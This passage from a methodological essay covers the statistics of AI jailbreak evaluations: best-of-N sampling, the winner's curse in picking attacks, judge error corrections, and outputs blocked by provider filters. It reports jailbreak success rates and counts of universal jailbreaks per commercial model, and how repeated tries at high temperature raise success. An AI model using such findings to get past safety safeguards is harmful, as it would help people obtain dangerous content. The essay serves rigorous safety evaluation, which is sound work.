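Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings. The single-response rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one. Over 49 tries, even a 5% chance per response gives a best-of-49 rate of 92%.

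An attack that uses many responses therefore needs a placebo run with equally many responses. Chouldechova and colleagues did this for 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at least one response judged a success. The earlier study had reported 31% for single responses to the same unaltered requests and 88% for its best jailbreak, which used about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60% on this model, which suggests that repeating the unaltered request worked better than they did. Some of the 160 requests are harmless, including some of the political ones discussed earlier, so the 83% measures compliance rather than harm.

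Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistakenly passes 1% of failed responses and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of 50 failed responses about 40% of the time. A scoring model trained like the judge will tend to pick the responses that the judge mistakenly passes.

### Estimating the risk from many tries

Testing every prompt 1,000 times takes a lot of compute, but putting estimates from fewer tries into the formula understates the risk. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of producing no success in 100 tries. Its estimated rate would then be zero, and the formula would give it no chance of success in any number of tries, even though it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

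Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this problem by estimating how success rates vary across prompts. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and fit its two parameters to the number of successes for each prompt. One parameter, α, governs how quickly the remaining prompts give way as tries accumulate. A small α means that many prompts have success rates close to zero, so progress is slow. For large numbers of tries, the prediction is approximately

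rate at *N* tries = 1 − (1 − rate at *n* tries) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.3 and 60% of prompts have succeeded within 100 tries. Going to 1,000 tries multiplies the remaining 40% by 0.1^0.3, about half, so the predicted success rate is 80%. Reaching 95% would take about 100,000 tries.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple formula. In one case, an attack that makes random changes to the text reached 92.6% on GPT-4.1-mini, where the simple formula had predicted 77.2% and the fitted model 89.4%. This attack did worse on single tries than one that uses a specially trained model, but overtook it within 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, the other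 attack had reached 75.2%. Researchers who rank attacks therefore have to report the number of tries.

The predictions apply only to requests like those tested, with the same attack, model and judge. The experiment also cannot reveal judging errors, because Feng and colleagues used the same judge to produce both the data for the prediction and the result they compared it with.

### The winner's curse

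The score of the best of many attacks will usually overstate how well that attack would do again. Suppose a researcher tries 50 variants of an attack on 50 prompts each, and every variant has a true success rate of 20%. On average, a variant succeeds on 10 prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The highest-scoring variant will typically succeed on 16 or 17 by chance, so the researcher reports a success rate of about 33%. On 50 fresh prompts, the same variant should succeed on about 10, or 20%.

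This overestimate is called the winner's curse, a form of regression to the mean. In the invented example, trying 500 variants instead of 50 would raise the best score to just under 39%. Keeping 50 variants but testing each on 500 prompts would lower it to about 24%. Real variants differ in strength, so the winner is usually better than average, but by less than its score suggests.

The winner's curse is well known from auctions, genetics and clinical trials. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) measured it on 14 leaderboards that rank language models rather than attacks, but the statistical problem is the same. The study split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, picked the leader on one half and rescored it on the other, repeating this 200 times. Averaged across the benchmarks, the leader's first score was off by 2.38 percentage points. The error should be smaller by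 a factor of about √2 on a full benchmark, which has twice as many tasks as a half.

They also developed a correction for leaderboards with no tasks set aside. It repeatedly draws a smaller random set of tasks, ranks the models on that set, and compares the winner's score there with the same model's score on the full benchmark. The average excess, scaled to the full number of tasks, estimates how much of the leader's score is due to luck. In the split-half test, this correction cut the error from 2.38 points to 0.73. It can leave some bias, or overcorrect, when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

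On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the correction lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. That 0.9-point drop is larger than seven of the 13 rises in the benchmark's top score in 2025. The largest corrections, 3.1 and 3.9 points, were on benchmarks of only 50 tasks, and the jailbreak study by Nguyen and colleagues used the same number of harmful requests. Halving the expected error takes about four times as many tasks.

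The correction uses task-by-task results for every competitor. A reader therefore cannot apply it to a paper that publishes only its best attack.

### Separate selection and test sets

Researchers can remove the bias by choosing an attack on one set of prompts and measuring it on another. In the invented example, the researcher picks the highest-scoring variant on the first 50 prompts and reports its success rate on the second 50. Because the second set did not affect the choice, the expected result is the true 20%, however many variants the researcher tested. The estimate is still imprecise, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

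This protection holds only if nobody uses the second set to choose a variant. If the researcher tests the five leading variants on the second set and reports the best of them, the expected score rises to about 27%. The researcher would then need a third set of prompts to score the chosen variant without selection bias.

### How the source of attacks changes the count

The number of successful attacks also depends on how the attacks were put together. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of commercial models by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California. FAR.AI built 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques: 1,000 combinations were drawn at random, and one experienced specialist put together 500. The tests used 72 harmful requests in each of five areas, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal for a model if it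 succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area. The results for the four main models, tested in June and July 2026, were as follows.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
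| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) states that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by an order of magnitude for some models. The raw counts understate the difference because the specialist supplied only half as many attacks. The specialist's count is six times as high for Grok 4.5 and 13 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the rates are 12 and 26 times as high. Pooling all the attacks on Grok 4.5 would give a rate of 30% (448 out of 1,500), but that figure depends on the arbitrary decision to test two random attacks for every expert-guided one.

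The 6.3% estimates how often a random combination of these techniques would count as universal on Grok 4.5, with a 95% interval from 5.0% to 8.0%. The 77% describes one specialist's choices. Timm and colleagues give intervals for both groups, but an interval calculated from one specialist's attacks cannot show how well another specialist's attacks would have worked. But the winner's curse does not necessarily inflate the 77%. The specialist relied on experience of what tends to work, and to the extent that this experience came from other tests, it served as a selection set and the leaderboard as a test set.

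The source of the attacks had much less effect on the pattern of weaknesses. Timm and colleagues compared the average success rates of random and expert-guided attacks across the five areas for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rank correlation was 0.93, so both kinds of attack largely did well in the same areas.

To save money, Timm and colleagues tested the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on another 24, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they ran it on the full set of 72. That set includes the 32 requests from the earlier stages, so the selection and test sets overlap. The resulting bias is probably small, because an attack able to reach 75% would usually pass the 50% screens easily.

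Chance matters more at the final threshold. If the requests are treated as a random sample, an attack with a true success rate of 70% would still reach 75% on 72 requests about one time in five. Counting successes only on the 40 requests not used for screening would completely separate selection from testing, but the smaller sample would give chance a larger effect at the threshold.

A count of zero also has a margin of error. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so if the random draws were representative, about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore warns that a model with no universal jailbreak in these tests is not certified secure.

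### The 100 datasets with the most leakage

Researchers can also select the datasets on which attacks had the largest measured effect. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, tested attacks on synthetic data, artificial records that an organisation can release in place of real ones. The attacker tries to work out whether a particular real record was used to train the generator. Ward and colleagues combined 35 real datasets with nine generators to produce 1,525 synthetic datasets, then compared nine attacks, including their own, Gen-LRA.

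Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that an attack gives a higher score to a random training record than to a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on 38.6% of all the synthetic datasets, more than twice the share of any other attack.

Ward and colleagues also report averages over the 100 datasets with the most detected leakage, because the choice of attack matters most in practice there. They select these datasets separately for each measure. Among those chosen by AUC, Gen-LRA averaged 0.589 and the next-best attack 0.579. Among those chosen by the share of training records identified without any false alarms, Gen-LRA averaged 5.1% and the next-best attack 3.7%.

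These figures describe the leakiest fifteenth of the benchmark, and some of the measured leakage there may be due to chance. If no dataset leaked anything, the top 100 of 1,525 by a single attack's AUC would still average about 0.525 with 1,000 training records and 1,000 outside records per test, the most that Ward and colleagues used. With 200 of each, they would average about 0.556. The observed 0.589 is higher than both, which is good evidence of real leakage, but it probably overstates the amount of leakage.

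The selection could also favour some attacks over others. If a dataset's leakage is defined as the highest AUC any attack achieved on it, an attack that often scores highest will have lucky results that bring datasets into the top 100 and then raise its average. Ward and colleagues used five random seeds, so they could check for this by choosing the leakiest combinations of dataset and generator on two seeds and comparing the attacks on the other three.

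One generator, RealTabFormer, produced 42 of the 100 datasets with the highest AUC, whereas an equal share would have been about 11. RealTabFormer often makes near-exact copies of training records. Ward and colleagues argue that this puts Gen-LRA at a disadvantage, because attacks that look for the nearest synthetic record are most competitive when there are such copies. Gen-LRA's median AUC in the top 100, 0.594, is slightly above its mean, so a few extreme results do not explain its lead. The top-100 results therefore give fairly good support to the claim that Gen-LRA is a strong choice where leakage is worst, but they do not support 0.589 as an estimate for synthetic data in general.

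Gen-LRA has a setting for how many nearby synthetic records to examine, which Ward and colleagues fixed at 10 throughout the benchmark. They also suggest that an auditor who knows which records were in the training data could try every value and report the strongest result, which would take little extra computation. This could bring back the winner's curse, because the best of many settings tends to look better than it is, although the error will be small if neighbouring settings give similar scores. An auditor can avoid this error by choosing the setting on half of the known records and reporting the result on the other half.

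### When the best case is the right evidence

There are good reasons to look for extreme results. An attacker who can choose will use the strongest attack available and try it many times, so an average over weak attacks can make a system look safer than it is. An average over datasets can likewise hide the fact that a generator copies people's records. One verified success also disproves the claim that a safeguard always works, however many attempts failed before it. Chouldechova and colleagues note that people who test AI systems by attacking them often want such an existence proof, or examples of unexpected behaviour, and don't need to measure a rate. A litigant who shows a court only the prompts that worked, or a researcher who extracts a book already known to be memorised, can also prove that something is possible.

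The proof holds only if the success is real. Suppose 10,000 outputs contain one real success and the judge mislabels 1% of failures as successes. The judge will then label about 100 outputs as successes, nearly all of them wrongly. Because the judge's label is weak evidence, someone has to check the output offered as proof.

A best-of-50 success rate can show what an attacker could achieve with 50 tries, if the attacker can recognise a success. Measuring how well the winning attack works requires testing it on fresh prompts, and estimating how common successful attacks are requires knowing how many attacks were tried and how they were chosen. Comparing the best results against two systems requires equal effort on both. In the invented example of the winner's curse, the best attack success rate would be nearly 39% for a system that faced 500 variants and 33% for an equally safe one that faced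 50, so the first system would appear weaker.

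## Checking only some outputs by hand

Checking outputs by hand is slow, so researchers often have an automatic judge score every output and ask people to check only some of them, usually concentrating on those the judge flagged as successes. A useful judge flags actual successes at a much higher rate than failures, so the checked subsample has a selection ratio well above 1. This distorts both the attack success rate and the judge's apparent accuracy.

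Medical studies of screening tests have the same problem. Doctors tend to order an invasive confirmatory test only after a positive screening result, so these studies include few of the patients whose disease the screening test missed. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. Begg and Greenes (1983) published the standard correction in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*.

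### Verification bias in a worked example

Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 outputs. People check all 200 and find 150 real successes. They also check 80 of the 800 unflagged outputs, chosen at random, and find 4 more.

| Judge's verdict | Outputs | Checked by people | Successes found | Estimated successes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 80 | 4 | 40 |
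| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 154 | 190 |

Pooling all the checked outputs gives 154 successes in 280, or 55%. This is far too high because flagged outputs make up 71% of the checked set but only 20% of the whole. Counting only the flagged successes gives 150 in 1,000, or 15%, which is too low because it treats every unflagged output as a failure. The correct calculation weights each checked unflagged output by 10, since 80 of the 800 were checked. The 4 successes among those 80 then represent about 40, and the estimated attack success rate is 190 in 1,000, or 19%.

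People checked 81% of the estimated successes and 16% of the failures, a selection ratio of about 5.2. The judge's own figure of 20% is nearly right only because its 50 false alarms roughly cancel the 40 successes it missed.

The judge's sensitivity, or true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that it flags. Its specificity is the share of failures that it leaves unflagged. Weighting the checked outputs lowers the sensitivity from 150 out of 154 (97%) to 150 out of 190 (79%) and raises the specificity from 76 out of 126 (60%) to 760 out of 810 (94%). The judge therefore misses a fifth of the successes and seldom flags a failure, although without weights it seems to catch nearly every success and raise many false alarms.

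Two other measures need no correction. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are successes, is 75% with or without weights, and 95% of unflagged outputs are failures either way. Each is calculated from outputs with the same verdict, so checking one verdict more heavily than the other doesn't bias it. The method of Begg and Greenes combines these two shares with the number of outputs under each verdict.

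The method assumes that, among outputs with the same verdict, an output's chance of being checked does not depend on whether the attack succeeded. Choosing outputs at random guarantees this. If reviewers had picked the 80 unflagged outputs that looked most suspicious, the 4 successes they found would probably represent far fewer than 40, and the 19% estimate would be too high.

The estimate also depends heavily on those 4 outputs. Finding 4 successes in 80 is compatible with a success rate of about 1% to 12% among unflagged outputs. The overall attack success rate could therefore lie between 16% and 25%, and the judge's sensitivity between 60% and 93%.

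Checking every flagged output is not the best use of reviewers' time either. By the usual approximation, the design above has a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. If reviewers split the same 280 checks between 100 flagged and 180 unflagged outputs, the margin would fall to about 2.5 points.

Reviewers' mistakes do the most harm among the unflagged outputs, where each mistake counts ten times. If a reviewer wrongly marks 5% of failures as successes, 80 unflagged failures will yield 4 false successes on average, the same number as in the example, even if the judge missed nothing. It is worth having a second person check every success found there.

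### Studies that check only flagged outputs

Sometimes people don't check the unflagged outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits judges of jailbreak attempts, using 100 harmful requests, four openly downloadable models and five ways of prompting them. A judge called StrongREJECT scored every output from 0 to 1, and people then labelled only outputs that scored above 0.5. They labelled 6,642 outputs and considered 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper's text mistakenly gives the harmful share as 78%.

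Labelling the rest by hand would have cost too much. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and the great majority end in refusals or irrelevant text. Labelling them all would have used up the budget on cases where a person and the judge agree.

The study corrects each attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In the invented example this gives 20% × 75% = 15%, which leaves out the successes the judge missed. Whenever a rate counts single outputs, the product equals the target rate times the judge's sensitivity, so the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back missed successes.

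Corrected rates therefore rank attacks properly only if the judge is equally sensitive to all of them, and labels on flagged outputs cannot show whether it is. In the case the study highlights, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it. There is good evidence that many of its apparent successes were false alarms, but its place at the bottom is less certain, because an attack that produces garbled text might also produce more successes that the judge misses.

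The study's success rates count a request as broken if the judge flags any output for it. When several outputs are flagged, the precision of a single output understates the chance that at least one is a real success. With a precision of 22% and independent outputs, ten flagged outputs would contain at least one real success 92% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request.

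The study's title comes from a test of four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled outputs, half of them harmful. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. But StrongREJECT had already classed every output in that test as harmful, so the harmless half consisted entirely of its false alarms and included no plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

In the invented example, suppose a second judge flags 30 of the first judge's 50 false alarms and none of the other 760 failures. Its specificity is 40% on the outputs the first judge flagged and 96% on all outputs. Real judges may well behave like this, since the study found that they tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. The study's result is a serious warning to anyone who uses one judge to confirm another's verdicts, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the judges are across everything an attack produces.

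A modest random sample of unflagged outputs would have helped. If people checked 300 and found no successes, they could conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the unflagged outputs were successes. In a large set, that could still leave many undetected, since 1% of 10,000 outputs is 100.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

When people have measured a judge's error rates, researchers can use them to correct its verdicts on other outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for what a judge will report on average. With *a* as the target rate,

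observed rate = true-positive rate × *a* + false-positive rate × (1 − *a*)

The false-positive rate is the share of failures that the judge flags, or 1 minus the specificity. In their example, two systems have the same target rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. It reports an attack success rate of 0.6 for system B and 0.46 for system A. It must therefore flag 90% of successes and 30% of failures from B, but 76% of successes and 16% of failures from A. The false difference arises despite equal accuracy because most of the judge's mistakes on B are flagged failures, while most of its mistakes on A are missed successes.

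In practice, judges' error rates can differ between models and between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study whose judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of declining for compliance, but seldom made this mistake with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may confuse the model into rambling answers, which some judges count as successes.

Solving the formula for *a* gives the correction:

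*a* = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The formula gives 0.5 for both systems. In the example of 1,000 outputs, it gives (20% − 6.2%) / (78.9% − 6.2%) = 19%, as before. But it needs error rates free of verification bias. With the unweighted rates from the checked set, it gives (20% − 39.7%) / (97.4% − 39.7%) = −34%, which is impossible.

Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models as judges. The paper estimates the two error rates from a calibration set, a smaller set of outputs with both human and model verdicts. It also proposes a way to divide the human labels that narrows the confidence interval.

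The correction is fragile when successes are rare, because the false-positive rate can then be nearly as large as the observed rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model's judgements of whether pairs of review items were similar, across 65,704 pairs. The model had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its false-positive rate was 3.2%. If it called 5% of a large group of pairs similar (an invented figure), the corrected rate would be 2.2%. But 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate between 0.7% and 9%, and over that range the corrected rate falls from 5% to zero.

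The study recalculates each result 10,000 times, drawing new error rates and a new selection of papers each time, so its intervals reflect both sources of uncertainty. It also states its assumption that the model's error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs, which no such recalculation can test.

The method becomes unreliable with very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For one film dataset, the estimate of the judge's specificity used only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The study kept its uncorrected rates as the main result. It also discloses that the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which can bias people towards agreeing with it and make the judge look more accurate than it is.

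Even a large set of labels does not help if it comes from a system other than the one being measured. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model in a comparison. With the two systems above, correcting system A's observed 0.46 with system B's error rates gives (0.46 − 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.27. The true value is 0.5, so the correction makes the estimate much worse.

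The error is largest when the judge is weak. The denominator of the correction is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A judge with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity has a denominator of 0.2, and dividing by it makes any error in the numerator five times as large.

### Inverse-probability weighting

The weight of 10 in the worked example is an example of inverse-probability weighting. The researcher first sets each output's inclusion probability, which here is the chance that a person will check it. People then check the outputs selected at random with those probabilities. Each success they find counts as 1 divided by its inclusion probability, and each failure counts as 0. The researcher adds these values and divides the sum by the total number of outputs.

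This works because the weight exactly offsets the chance of being left out. An unflagged success has a 10% chance of entering the checked set and counts as 10 when it does, so it contributes 1 on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however good the judge is, though a poor judge makes it less precise.

The method needs the kind of probability sample that Kawano and colleagues recommend, in which every output has a known, nonzero chance of being sampled. An output with no chance of being sampled has no weight, and the outputs that people checked cannot represent it. Reweighting the labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore cannot recover the successes that StrongREJECT missed. Outputs that only the provider can see cause difficulty for the same reason.

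Very small checking probabilities satisfy the rule but make the estimate unstable. If people checked only 8 of the 800 unflagged outputs, each checked output would have a weight of 100, and one success among them would raise the estimated attack success rate by 10 percentage points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Inverse-probability weighting uses the judge only to decide which outputs people check. Prediction-powered inference also uses its verdicts in the estimate. The researcher first calculates the judge's success rate over all the outputs. On the checked outputs, the researcher then finds how far the human verdicts differ from the judge's on average, weighting each difference by the inverse of its inclusion probability. Adding that average difference to the judge's rate gives the estimate:

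estimate = judge's rate on all outputs + weighted average of (human verdict − judge's verdict)

In the worked example, the judge's rate is 20%. Each of its 50 false alarms is a difference of −1 with a weight of 1, and each of the 4 misses is a difference of +1 with a weight of 10. The weighted differences sum to −10 over 1,000 outputs, or −1 percentage point, so the estimate is 19%. This matches the earlier figure because the weights already reproduce the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs exactly.

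The common version of the method weights every checked output equally, which is right only if all outputs had the same chance of being checked. Applied to the 280 outputs in the example, it would put the judge's overcount at 46 in 280, or 16.4 percentage points, and the attack success rate at 3.6%.

When people check a simple random sample, a good judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose they check 280 of the 1,000 outputs at random. The margin of error is about 3.9 points if the estimate uses only their verdicts, and about 3.0 with prediction-powered inference. The margin is smaller because person and judge disagree on only 9% of the outputs, so the differences between their verdicts vary less than the person's verdicts do.

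Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared prediction-powered inference with the Rogan–Gladen correction. They proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples if the checked outputs are a random subset and the judge is imperfect but better than guessing. It avoids dividing by the small denominator that magnifies errors in the Rogan–Gladen correction.

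They also studied a refinement called PPI++, which adds a setting for how much to rely on the judge. At zero, the estimate uses only the human labels, and at one, it is the same as the ordinary method's. For yes-or-no verdicts in large samples, the best setting gives the most precise estimate the data allow. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of the ordinary method. When the judge had 60% sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

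Chen, Lu and colleagues then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. They had between 414 and 494 votes for each of three pairs of models. To estimate how often people preferred the first model in each pair, with a 90% interval, they treated a random 10% of the votes as the human labels and used two language models to judge the rest. They repeated the split 1,000 times.

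Intervals that took the judges' verdicts at face value never contained the true rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which made them almost uninformative. Ordinary prediction-powered intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

The judges in this test were poor, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 1.14 and 1.46. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given a 90% interval roughly 25 points wide. Judges this weak therefore added little if anything, and the ordinary method did worse than using the human labels alone. The refinement protects against relying too much on a bad judge, but it cannot replace human labels.

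All of these results assume that the judge's verdict doesn't influence which outputs get checked. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest a more general method for designs where it does, as a direction for further work. The method predicts each output's chance of success from the judge's verdict and features of the output, such as its topic, then adds the human corrections with inverse-probability weights. It also allows the judge's error rates to vary between kinds of output, which the basic Rogan–Gladen correction does not.

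### Samples spread across the judge's scores

Many studies check outputs by hand to test whether their judge is reliable, but don't adjust the judge's success rate. Several recent benchmarks sample these outputs from every band of scores, much as Walsh and Ivan did.

Zheng and colleagues checked some of the judge's grades by hand for *Counter-GEO-Bench*, their test of false claims planted in web pages. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had graded each answer as a full success, a partial success or a failure. Two annotators then graded 50 answers from each of three models under attack, sampled to balance the judge's three grades. The judge's grades matched one annotator's on 83% of the 150 answers and the other's on 91%. The annotators matched each other on 82%, so by this standard the judge was about as reliable as a person.

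These percentages describe agreement in a sample with equal numbers of each grade. In the full run, one of the models, Gemma 4, had 139 partial successes and only 38 failures, so each sampled partial success stands for more than three times as many answers as each sampled failure. Every disagreement was between neighbouring grades, so either the judge or the human grader had always chosen "partial". Agreement may well be lower across the full run than in the sample, because the sample contains too few of the answers that the judge graded partial.

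The balance also lowers the success rate. The judge's grades divide the 150 sampled answers into 51 failures, 55 partial successes and 44 full successes, which is slightly less even than the described design. With partial successes counted as half, these grades average 48%, compared with 56% over all 741 answers. The annotators' grades for the same 150 answers average 50% and 49%, which gives no sign that the judge's grades are too high, though these averages are unweighted.

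In *EvoCowork*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used finer score bands to sample outputs from a benchmark of office work, such as preparing documents and spreadsheets. The benchmark doesn't test attacks, but its sampling design would suit a study of them. They drew 240 of 1,440 scored outputs, with 60 from each of four kinds of task and equal numbers from four levels of difficulty. They divided each of these groups into four bands by score: exactly zero, above zero to 33, above 33 to 67, and above 67 to 100. They took at least two outputs from every non-empty band and filled the remaining places in proportion to the bands' sizes.

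They deliberately kept the outputs with a score of zero, including those where a required file was missing, because they reasoned that a judge's error matters most there. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out the matching band for attacks, which holds the outputs that the judge scored as complete failures and is where any missed successes would be.

Liu and colleagues found that the gap between the judge's score and the human score averaged 3.8 points for spreadsheets and 9.6 for presentations. They mention no weights, although their design gives outputs unequal chances of selection. For each kind of task, the easiest level has 72 outputs and the medium level has 108, but each supplies 15 to the sample, so an easy output is on average one and a half times as likely to be selected as a medium one. A limit of two outputs per task alters the chances further. Estimating the average gap over all 1,440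 outputs would require working out these probabilities, perhaps by simulating the draw many times.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) gives the clearest statement of what a hand-checked sample can support. Its benchmark tests whether language models can find formulas that explain scientific data, and it relies on model judges for three kinds of verdict. For each kind, the researchers drew 135 items, 15 from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's score levels. Five experts labelled the items without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model.

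On the most detailed scale, which measures how much of a hidden formula a model recovered, the judge matched the experts' combined verdict exactly for 67% of items and came within one level for 98.5%. Huang and colleagues state that such figures describe reliability on the validation sample, not average agreement over the benchmark's raw output. The two could differ considerably because full recoveries make up about a quarter of the sample, by design, but only about an eighth of the benchmark's results.

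The same caution applies to Cohen's kappa, a popular measure of agreement that is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa is meant to account for how common each verdict is, but it still depends on which outputs people checked. In the worked example, the judge and reviewers agree on 81% of the 280 checked outputs, with a kappa of 0.60. When the checked outputs are weighted to represent all 1,000, agreement is 91% and kappa is 0.71. A sample with too many easy outputs would instead make both unweighted figures too high.

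## Outputs that a provider blocks or withholds

Researchers who test a commercial AI system see only what its provider lets through. The provider may block some answers, suspend the researchers' account, show only a summary of the model's reasoning, or publish only part of a test. The missing outputs never reach a judge, so checking the remaining ones more carefully cannot make up for their absence.

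### How outputs go missing

Many providers run filters, separate programs that check prompts or answers for dangerous content and return an error or an empty response when they find it. A filter that checks answers tends to remove harmful ones, which would have counted as successful attacks, so leaving out the blocked attempts makes the underlying model look safer than it is. Leaving out attempts blocked by a filter that checks only prompts can make the model look less safe than it is, if the filter mostly blocks blunt requests that the model would have refused anyway.

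Account suspensions and rate limits (caps on how many requests an account can send in a given time) usually remove the later attempts in an experiment. If researchers test attacks one after another, the last attacks get the fewest tries. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that providers can more easily filter an attack that sends many very similar prompts. When an attack counts as successful if its best try succeeds, losing tries lowers its success rate, so the measured rate may understate what an attacker with several accounts could achieve.

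Some models write long reasoning before they answer, and the provider may show only a summary of it. If harmful text anywhere in the reasoning counts as a successful attack, evaluators can miss successes that the summary leaves out, which lowers the measured success rate. The summary doesn't affect the rate if only the final answer counts.

When a provider publishes only some of its test prompts or example outputs, the rate measured from them can be wrong in either direction. It will be too low if the provider withheld the most dangerous examples, and too high if it published mainly striking failures.

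### Three success rates from one experiment

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers make 1,000 attempts to attack a model. The provider returns an output for 600 attempts and blocks the other 400. Of the 600 outputs, 120 are successes. The success rate is 20% (120 of 600) if the researchers leave out the blocked attempts, 12% (120 of 1,000) if they count them as failures, and 52% (520 of 1,000) if they count them as successes.

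The 12% figure is correct for the deployed system, including its filter, if a blocked answer gives the attacker nothing. It would be too low if the filter blocked some answers only after the attacker had received the harmful part. The 20% figure is correct for the returned outputs and is useful to someone studying what gets past the filter.

The success rate of attacks on the model without its filter is a separate quantity, which matters if an attacker finds a way around the filter or another company offers the same model without one. Here, a blocked attempt counts as a success if it would have succeeded with the filter off. Anywhere from none to all of the 400 blocked attempts might have succeeded, so from the data alone, the success rate across all the attempts tested could be anywhere between 12% and 52%.

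### Worst-case bounds

The two ends of that range are worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest rates compatible with the data when nobody makes any assumption about the missing outcomes. If *s* is the number of observed successes divided by all attempts, and *m* is the share of attempts with no outcome, then

*s* ≤ target rate ≤ *s* + *m*

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used such bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers but gave them up because they were often very wide. The economist Charles Manski revived the approach. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces it to his 1989 work and recommends starting with the bounds, because conclusions that need no assumptions are the most credible. The usual alternative is to assume that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. This gives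 a single figure, but the assumption may be hard to believe.

The bounds are always *m* apart, here 40 percentage points. More attempts would not narrow the gap if the provider kept blocking the same share of outputs, because this uncertainty is separate from sampling error, a distinction that *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses.

Researchers can narrow the range by justifying a limit on the selection ratio *r*, which here compares how often successes and failures get past the filter. For an observed rate of 20%, the formula for recovering the target rate gives the following ranges.

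| Assumption about r | Success rate without the filter |
|---|---|
| None | 12% to 52% |
| At most 1 (successes are no more likely than failures to get through) | 20% to 52% |
| Between 1/2 and 2 | 12% to 33% |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 20% to 33% |
| Exactly 1 | 20% |

In the third row, a ratio of 2 would imply a rate of 11%, but the data rule out any rate below 12%. Without any assumption, the data limit *r* to between about 0.23 and 1.83 in this example.

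Researchers need evidence to set a limit on *r*. If they know that a filter reads answers, a ratio below 1 is plausible, and testing a similar filter on an openly downloadable model could suggest how far below. Without such evidence, they can report the range for several limits and let readers choose the limit they find believable.

### How published evaluations count blocks

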